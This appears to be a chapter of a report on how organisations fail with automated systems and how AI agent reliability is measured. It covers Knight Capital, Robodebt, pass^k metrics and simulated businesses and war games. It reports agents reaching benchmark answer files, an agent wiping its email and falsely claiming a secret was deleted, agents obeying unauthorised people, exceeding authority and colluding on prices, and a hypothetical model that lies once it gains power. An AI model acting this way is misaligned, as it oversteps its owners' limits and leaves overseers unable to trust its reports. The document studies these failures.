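Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in ordinary trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

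The software split each large customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed a new function that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

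When the market opened, the eighth server began running Power Peg with no working counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but that made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight's trading helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

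Both of Perrow's properties were present. Leaving the old code in place, moving the counter, reusing the switch and missing a server did serious damage only in combination, and the speed of trading left little time to find the cause. But Knight had missed an earlier chance to find it. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

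Other safeguards also failed. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop new orders. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, which supports the high-reliability school. Perrow's supporters could answer that another combination of faults would have got past that check. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data. The firm prevented that fault from recurring but did not investigate more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

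Knight was a sizeable firm with safeguards in some parts of its business. Some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically if losses became excessive, and other groups had written procedures for installing code. A capable organisation can therefore be vulnerable in a single process. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013), a small sum compared with its losses from the fault.

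### Robodebt: four years of false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage slowly. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated system to look for social security overpayments. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared each fortnight's share with the income the person had reported.

Consider someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits while out of work for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system treated her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. She then had to prove otherwise or face a demand for repayment.

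The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The average demand was about A$4,100, which people often could not afford. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

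Before automation, staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year. The automated system could reportedly send out that many notices in a week. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the conclusion of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

Unlike Knight's engineers, officials had years to correct the error, and several bodies existed to make them do so. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Public criticism was widespread by the end of 2016. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging, a figure that a minister in the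 next government cites in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

The department that ran the scheme neither appealed against these rulings nor changed its method. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. By not appealing, the department therefore also kept the rulings out of view. The manager of its appeals branch told the Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than three a month. Even allowing for other duties, a shortage of readers does not explain the failure very well.

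The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme and found in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and judged the admissible evidence too weak for prosecution.

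Perrow's theory explains little of Robodebt, because the fault was a single false assumption that anyone could check with pencil and paper. Vaughan's account only partly fits, because she describes sincere misjudgement, whereas some officials deliberately concealed facts. In a preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Royal Commissioner names the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies as ineffective in hindering the scheme. Slow harm gives people time to intervene, but that time is useless if those who can stop the process ignore warnings or never receive them.

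### How much blame unpredictability can carry

The programs involved in the Knight and Robodebt failures were not language models. They followed fixed rules and would have repeated the same mistakes given the same input, so replacing every agent with a perfectly repeatable one would not have made either organisation safe. These two notorious failures show that a predictable program can do enormous harm in a weak institution, but they cannot show how often weak institutions turn small errors into disasters.

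Unpredictability can still make errors harder to find and fix. One careful test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when it should, whereas an agent may pass a test and then fail it when the wording changes slightly. Robodebt's victims could sue together because the same flawed method had produced their debts. If an agent had judged each case differently, its errors might have looked unrelated, and lawyers would have struggled to find the pattern. But an erratic agent might have wronged fewer people than a rule that made the same mistake every time.

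### Ten banks and one model

The danger of everyone making the same mistake extends beyond a single organisation. Suppose each of ten banks makes a serious error on 1 percent of days. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly five banks err on a given day is 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵, or about 2.4 in 100 million, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of ten. Including the chance that six or more err barely changes the result. Five or more banks would err on the same day about once in 40 million days, which is more than 100,000 years.

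Now suppose that all ten banks use one model, which errs for all of them at once on 1 percent of days. All ten then make errors on the same day three or four times a year. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, one every ten days, so a regulator who looked only at each bank's error rate would see no difference.

Harm may grow faster than the number of failures. When payments stop at one of ten banks, its customers may be able to use another, and repair specialists can concentrate on one problem. Customers lose that alternative when payments stop at all ten.

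Real banks would fall between these extremes, but even a little sharing changes the result. If a common fault hits all ten banks on 0.1 percent of days and their other errors are independent, five or more banks fail together about once every 1,000 days. If the banks instead share one model that errs on only 0.1 percent of days, a tenth as often as the separate models, they make 90 percent fewer errors in total but still fail together about once every 1,000 days. Each bank can therefore benefit from sharing a model even when the public is worse off.

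A shared model will not necessarily fail for everyone at once. An error triggered by unusual wording would probably affect different banks on different days, because their inputs differ. Simultaneous failures are more likely to come from a faulty update, an outage at the supplier or a blind spot that one news event exposes everywhere. Attackers can also cause them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that a weakness to one kind of attack can spread across all the uses of a model, and even to other models with a similar design.

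### What makes an institution vulnerable

The damage from a repeated error depends roughly on how many actions the system takes per minute, how much harm each does, how many minutes pass before someone stops it, and how much staff can later undo. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares.

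Several of the features that make an institution vulnerable can be measured before anything goes wrong.

| Feature | Possible measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow detection | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff find, and how long they take | Knight's staff did not act on 97 emails |
| No quick way to stop | Minutes needed to halt the process in a drill | Knight kept trading for 45 minutes |
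| Limits that do not bind | Share of limits that automatically block an action | Knight's $2 million limit blocked nothing |
| Weak correction | Share of successful appeals that lead to a change in the rule | 424 rulings did not end averaging |
| Poor recovery | Share of errors that staff can undo, and how long it takes | Robodebt refunds came years later |
| Lost skill | Time since each worker last did the task by hand | Engineers left with two faults a year |
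| Shared dependence | Number of organisations or functions that rely on one model or supplier | Ten banks with one model |

Such measures have to cover a single process, because an average for the whole firm would have hidden the gap in Knight's order software. They also depend on realistic test conditions, since staff who expect a drill may react faster than they would on an ordinary day.

Interactive complexity is harder to measure. An organisation can count the connections between its programs, but it can't tell from the count which combination of harmless decisions will eventually cause a problem. Candour is even harder to measure. An auditor can check whether managers answer safety objections in writing and whether overseers are independent of the people they oversee. But Australia's Ombudsman was independent, and his office still reached the wrong conclusion after an official misled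 it.

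## Tests that run the same agent many times

Suppose an airline is choosing between two AI agents that each get 80 percent of refund requests right. The steady agent always fails on group bookings, which make up 20 percent of requests, and never fails on anything else. The erratic agent fails one time in five on every kind of request. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that runs each task once and reports the average would give both agents the same score.

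The airline can use the steady agent safely by sending group bookings to its staff. Out of 1,000 requests, staff handle 200 and the agent handles the other 800 without an error. The erratic agent also makes 200 errors, but they could be in any of the requests, so staff would have to check all 1,000. The airline can divide the work between staff and agent only if someone can recognise the troublesome cases in advance.

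Repetition can reduce erratic errors. If the erratic agent drafts three independent decisions and the airline takes the majority, the result is right 89.6 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting doesn't help the steady agent, which makes the same mistake every time. Voting also triples the cost, and it has to happen before the agent acts, because a refund that has already gone out can't be recalled by a later vote.

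### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two easily confused measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Testers calculate the measure for each task and then average over the tasks.

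| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

A programmer who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works cares about pass@5 and might prefer the erratic agent. The airline cares about pass^k, because the agent gets one attempt at each customer's case and customers with identical cases expect identical answers.

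Real agents fall between these extremes. TinyFish's *what a benchmark score actually contains* describes an agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, the agent succeeded in more than 60 percent of single runs, but it passed fewer than 25 percent of tasks eight times out of eight. A purely erratic agent with a 60 percent success rate would have passed fewer than 2 percent of tasks all eight times (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017). An agent that always passed 24 percent of the tasks, and passed the others 48 percent of the time, would fit both figures.

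METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length it completes four times out of five. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). A model with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of a little over three hours and a 99 percent horizon of less than nine minutes.

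METR has measured 80 percent horizons that are shorter than this formula predicts. But neither horizon shows whether an agent performs consistently across runs. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks may complete the same half every time or a different half each time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University set out to measure aspects of reliability that an average score hides. They divided reliability into four dimensions that recur in engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence matches its results, and safety concerns how much harm its failures do.

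The team gave each dimension between two and four metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | How the team calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that someone would have to edit to turn one run into another |
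| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and calls, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
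| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
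| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it broke one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The steady agent scores 1 on outcome consistency because every p is either 0 or 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

An agent can be well calibrated without having good discrimination, which means being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, an agent that reports 80 percent confidence after every task and succeeds in 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a company decide which work to send to staff, because it is the same for successes and failures. If the agent had good discrimination, the company could accept the half of its work it was most confident in and send the rest to staff.

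The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The team reported safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still have a high average.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the team's current results, explains that the team's first formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to any task whose runs did not all agree. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as an even split. The team replaced the formula after readers noticed the mistake.

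The corrected formula gives agents scores that are too high when there are only a few runs. With five runs per task, as in these experiments, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would succeed at some tasks five times in a row by luck. The team chose to describe the runs it had observed, but an operator wants to know how the agent will perform in future runs.

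### How the team tested 15 models

The experiments used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, which require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes a database, for example by cancelling a booking. It succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

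Faulty answer keys can distort measured reliability as well as accuracy, because a model that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a very high reasoning setting, scored 67.7 percent for accuracy and 0.78 for predictability on the 26 sound tasks, compared with 51.6 percent and 0.65 on all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*.

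The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The team ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the variation came from sources such as rounding and not from random sampling. It then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance:

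- Another model reworded the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Software changed the format of data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- Software made calls to tools fail, for example by timing out or returning an error.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records and judged whether the agent had broken rules, such as those requiring it to check a customer's identity or refund the right amount.

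The Princeton team also had to stop agents from cheating on GAIA. The correct answers sat in a file that the agent could reach, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team closed these routes for the final version. With such leaks, an accuracy score would partly measure how well an agent could find the answers.

### Results by dimension

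Identical runs often ended differently. Under the old formula, outcome consistency was the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.538 on τ-bench, so its runs agreed on 14 of 26 tasks. On the other 12, the same request sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The highest outcome consistency score in the tracker's current table, averaged over both benchmarks, is 0.87 under the corrected formula. With five runs per task, that score means roughly 14 to 20 percent of tasks had mixed results.

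Agents took similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied. Even if every run reaches the right result, the order matters to an operator who wants to undo or audit an agent's work. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

**Robustness.** Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but the tool failure test was mild. Software made 20 percent of calls fail at first, then retried them up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery on successive tries. At those rates, only about one failure in ten would persist (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1), so errors would reach the agent on about 2 percent of calls.

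Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA. In Princeton's table, agents given reworded instructions kept between 76 and 96 percent of their normal accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think that τ-bench limits the effect because it offers few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question can search for the wrong thing and build on that mistake at every later step. Whole agents are therefore sensitive to wording, as Shimao and colleagues found with committees of models, although some agents are only slightly affected.

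**Predictability.** Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker's table succeeds on 80 percent of tasks but has a discrimination score of 0.54, where random guessing would give 0.5. Its confidence ratings would hardly help a company decide which answers to check. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing the task, which would be too late to stop a wrong refund.

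**Safety.** The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Even a compliance score of 0.98, among the highest in the table, means the agent breaks a rule in one task out of 50. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would break a rule in 200 of them.

### Did reliability really rise less than accuracy?

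Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. After adding the models from spring 2026, the Princeton team found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though every new model was noticeably more accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for reliability on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, according to *Agent*, the model's page on Princeton's tracker.

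Comparing accuracy with reliability is less straightforward than it looks, because the two scales behave differently. In the tracker's table, the least reliable agent has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable has 74.6 percent and 0.87. On a 100-point scale, the most reliable agent is 58 points higher in accuracy but only 18 points higher in reliability. The two improvements are much closer if we measure how far each score falls short of perfect, since the most reliable agent's shortfall is 70 percent smaller in accuracy and 58 percent smaller in reliability.

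Part of the problem is that weak agents can score well. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and one that solves few tasks may still solve them all when the wording changes. The least accurate agent in the table has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of several agents that solve three or four times as many tasks. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was above 0.8 for every agent, so it had little room to rise. The overall score also leaves out safety, which improved markedly.

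Accuracy affects the Brier score too. An agent that always states its own average success rate, and cannot tell which tasks it will fail, scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy. The separate metrics are better evidence than the overall score, and the weak discrimination on GAIA and the mixed results between identical runs do not depend on how the metrics are averaged.

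A review on the peer-review platform PREreview praises an earlier version of the work but objects to the equal weights. A bank, for example, would care far more about broken rules than about varying costs. The reviewer also suspects that some of the twelve metrics may overlap, so that the score counts one quality twice. The reviewer doubts that agents can report their own confidence well and points out that nobody has established how reliable the AI judge of harm is. The review asks for at least a discussion of how the method would have to change for fields such as healthcare and finance.

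Rabanser and colleagues accept several of these limits. They also tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each benchmark, so a different scaffold might change the results. They respond to the broader objection that reliability will follow once models are accurate enough. They agree that a model that never fails is reliable by definition, but say that current models are far from that point. They also accept that consistency is undesirable in some jobs, such as brainstorming.

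### Systematic and erratic error

Statisticians split error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its failure rate 1 − p is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). The erratic agent's failure rate of 0.2 consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, while all of the steady agent's error is bias.

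*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) used this kind of split to study how AI models will fail as they become more capable. It defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is 80 percent for the erratic agent and zero for the steady one. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their incoherence stayed level or increased.

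The paper concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the four-step argument describes a more likely danger than the paperclip maximiser does. But incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the agent gets safer. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 50 to 90 percent. Its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and its failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1, yet its incoherence rises from 50 to 90 percent. An operator therefore needs to know the total error as well as the incoherence.

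Errors on test questions are also weak evidence of a model's goals. A model could pursue a harmful goal and act erratically only because it was bad at achieving it. The finding about long tasks is more useful to a company that plans to let an agent work unattended for hours, because it suggests that a few good runs won't reliably predict the next one.

### What a clean record can prove

Repeated tests can put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when fn reaches about 3, so after n runs without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is why the administrator who found 100 proposals sound could not rule out a failure rate of 3 percent.

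| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

One failure among the 300,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000. An agent's true failure rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails exactly 1 in 100,000 times would get through 300,000 runs without a failure only 5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for an agent that fails 1 in a million times.

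Changes to the agent are a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. After a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the agent may behave differently, so earlier runs are no longer enough to show how it will behave. If each run took five minutes, 300,000 runs would take 25,000 hours of computing time, and 100 copies of the agent could finish them in about ten days.

Making the runs independent and representative is harder. Testers learn almost nothing about other requests by running one refund request 300,000 times. If they choose 100 kinds of request at random and the agent never fails, it could still fail every time on up to about 3 percent of all kinds, however often they repeat each one. The steady agent might pass such a test if the sample included no group bookings.

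Safety engineers set reliability targets far stricter than benchmarks of a few hundred tasks can verify. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's goal of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 for dangerous failures at SIL 4, the strictest level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. For a safety system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the SIL 4 range in the standard itself is 1 failure in 100,000 demands to 1 in 10,000.

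Under the 3/n rule, proving the aviation target by tests alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying nonstop would take about 34 years to log those hours, so engineers also rely on design and analysis. If two backup systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A company cannot assume that two agents running on the same model fail independently, because they may share a weakness.

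Aviation and industrial targets also depend on a definition of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that none of these exists yet for AI agents, which may encounter any web page or instruction and may reach a correct result by an unsafe route. The targets measure failures per hour or per demand, so they don't translate directly into failures per task. An agent that sorts internal mail doesn't need to be as safe as an airliner, but its operator still has to decide which failures matter and how many are tolerable before a test can be useful.

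### The argument that no test is enough

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests can never show that a language model is safe, because a model can face an effectively infinite number of situations and researchers can examine only a few. In his example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at a set time and then lie. Both rules fit every observation made before that time, so no earlier test can tell them apart.

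Arvan adds that nobody has tested how a model behaves when it has power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure. Researchers can only simulate this, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. He also rejects studies of a model's inner workings, because they too cover only a tiny part of what it might do. He concludes that society can control AI only the way it controls people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring or correcting bad behaviour.

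Arvan is right as a point of logic that a finite record fits many different rules, but this is true of everything we learn from experience. A bridge that has carried traffic for 50 years fits the rule "hold until next Tuesday, then collapse", and a clerk's honest record fits the rule "be honest until promoted". Engineers trust the bridge and dismiss the strange rule because they understand why the bridge stands. The practical question is how well researchers understand language models, and the existence of unlimited alternative rules does not answer it.

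His argument does expose a serious weakness in the 3/n rule, which assumes that the test runs are representative. If an agent behaves differently on a live system, 300,000 runs on a test copy can't measure that difference, and more runs wouldn't help. This can happen without any secret plan by the agent, because a live system has real customers, unfinished transactions and other programs changing the same records, all of which a test copy may lack.

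Operators can get more representative evidence by giving an agent limited permissions on a live system and recording what it does. The results apply only to the permissions it had. For example, a year of correctly restarting servers is not direct evidence of how an agent would use permission to delete them. The operator can withhold that permission until there is such evidence.

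## Experiments that put agents in charge of simulated organisations

Several research teams have given agents a whole shop, office or government to run, usually a small or imaginary one, and recorded what happened. They did so because a benchmark task takes an agent a few minutes and the next one starts afresh, while a real organisation runs for months. Its early mistakes persist, and customers, colleagues and rivals react to them.

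### A shop in an office lunchroom

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stacked the shelves. In the first phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of this phase, says the company would not hire the agent to run such a business.

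Other shops did little better. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the firm's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the lunchroom shop improved in its second phase. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and use a web browser to compare suppliers. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before it answered a request. The shop now rarely lost money in a week, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

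The later shopkeeper had largely stopped selling below cost, promising unrealistic deliveries and giving unwise discounts. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in a single business, and the customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic counts the compulsory procedures among its most effective changes, so an organisation that buys a newer model but writes no procedures may see less improvement.

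Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second AI agent with the title of chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

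Other errors persisted:

- The agents prepared to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a US law of 1958 forbids.
- After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
- It accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, and announced that another employee was the new chief executive.

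Each time, a person noticed and fixed the problem. The agents could not pay for anything without a human, and their customers were unusually attentive, with many looking for mistakes. The shop therefore provides reasonable evidence that newer agents still make errors of judgement, but little evidence about how much damage those errors do when nobody is watching.

### A simulated year of vending machines

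Andon Labs also built a computer simulation of this kind of business to compare models under the same conditions. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The main score is the average over five runs.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three newer models ran competing machines for a year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can have a high average balance despite one ruinous year, so an operator deciding whether to run an agent unsupervised also needs to know its lowest balance.

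The balance also doesn't show how an agent earned its money. The three models began to coordinate their prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Human shopkeepers who agreed on such a price in the United States could face prosecution, and an owner who looked only at the accounts would not know about the agreement. The newest models seem to be more competent shopkeepers than the one from 2025, but greater commercial skill can bring its own risks.

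### Six agents in a shared workplace

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much broader permissions than a shop agent, which has few tools. Their permissions were closer to those of an office assistant who is also the computer administrator. The agents worked for two weeks on chat servers that they shared with their owners and other people. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, files, email and memory that lasted between conversations. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

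Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. They identified at least ten significant security breaches, and the team describes 11 cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, accepted false identities, wasted computing resources in loops and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not.

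In one case, an agent had promised to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, and that person then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its entire local email setup and falsely reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

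The agent had asked for confirmation before it acted, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion instead of its owner. An approval step protects an organisation only if the request reaches someone with the authority and knowledge to refuse it. The false report would matter more in a vulnerable institution, because staff short of time are likely to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

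The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to help forge emails, declined to alter data directly when they were only allowed to use it through an approved interface, and in one case coordinated with each other about a suspicious request. Shapira and colleagues went looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to present, so the ratio of failures to refusals can't be read as a failure rate. They say they aimed to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and not to estimate how often they occur.

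These agents acted less independently than their permissions allowed. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. The team judges that the agents could carry out defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it over. An organisation therefore cannot count on such an agent to ask for help when it needs it, but it can withhold the permission to wipe an email account, which this experiment deliberately granted.

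### War games

In a war game, the agent runs or advises a government, and many of its choices cannot be reversed. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model control eight imaginary countries. They tried five models in turn, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

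All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that they found hard to predict. Countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with similar results for 12 later models. Companies have since replaced all five models, so Rivera and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest.

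In the most discussed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

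| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

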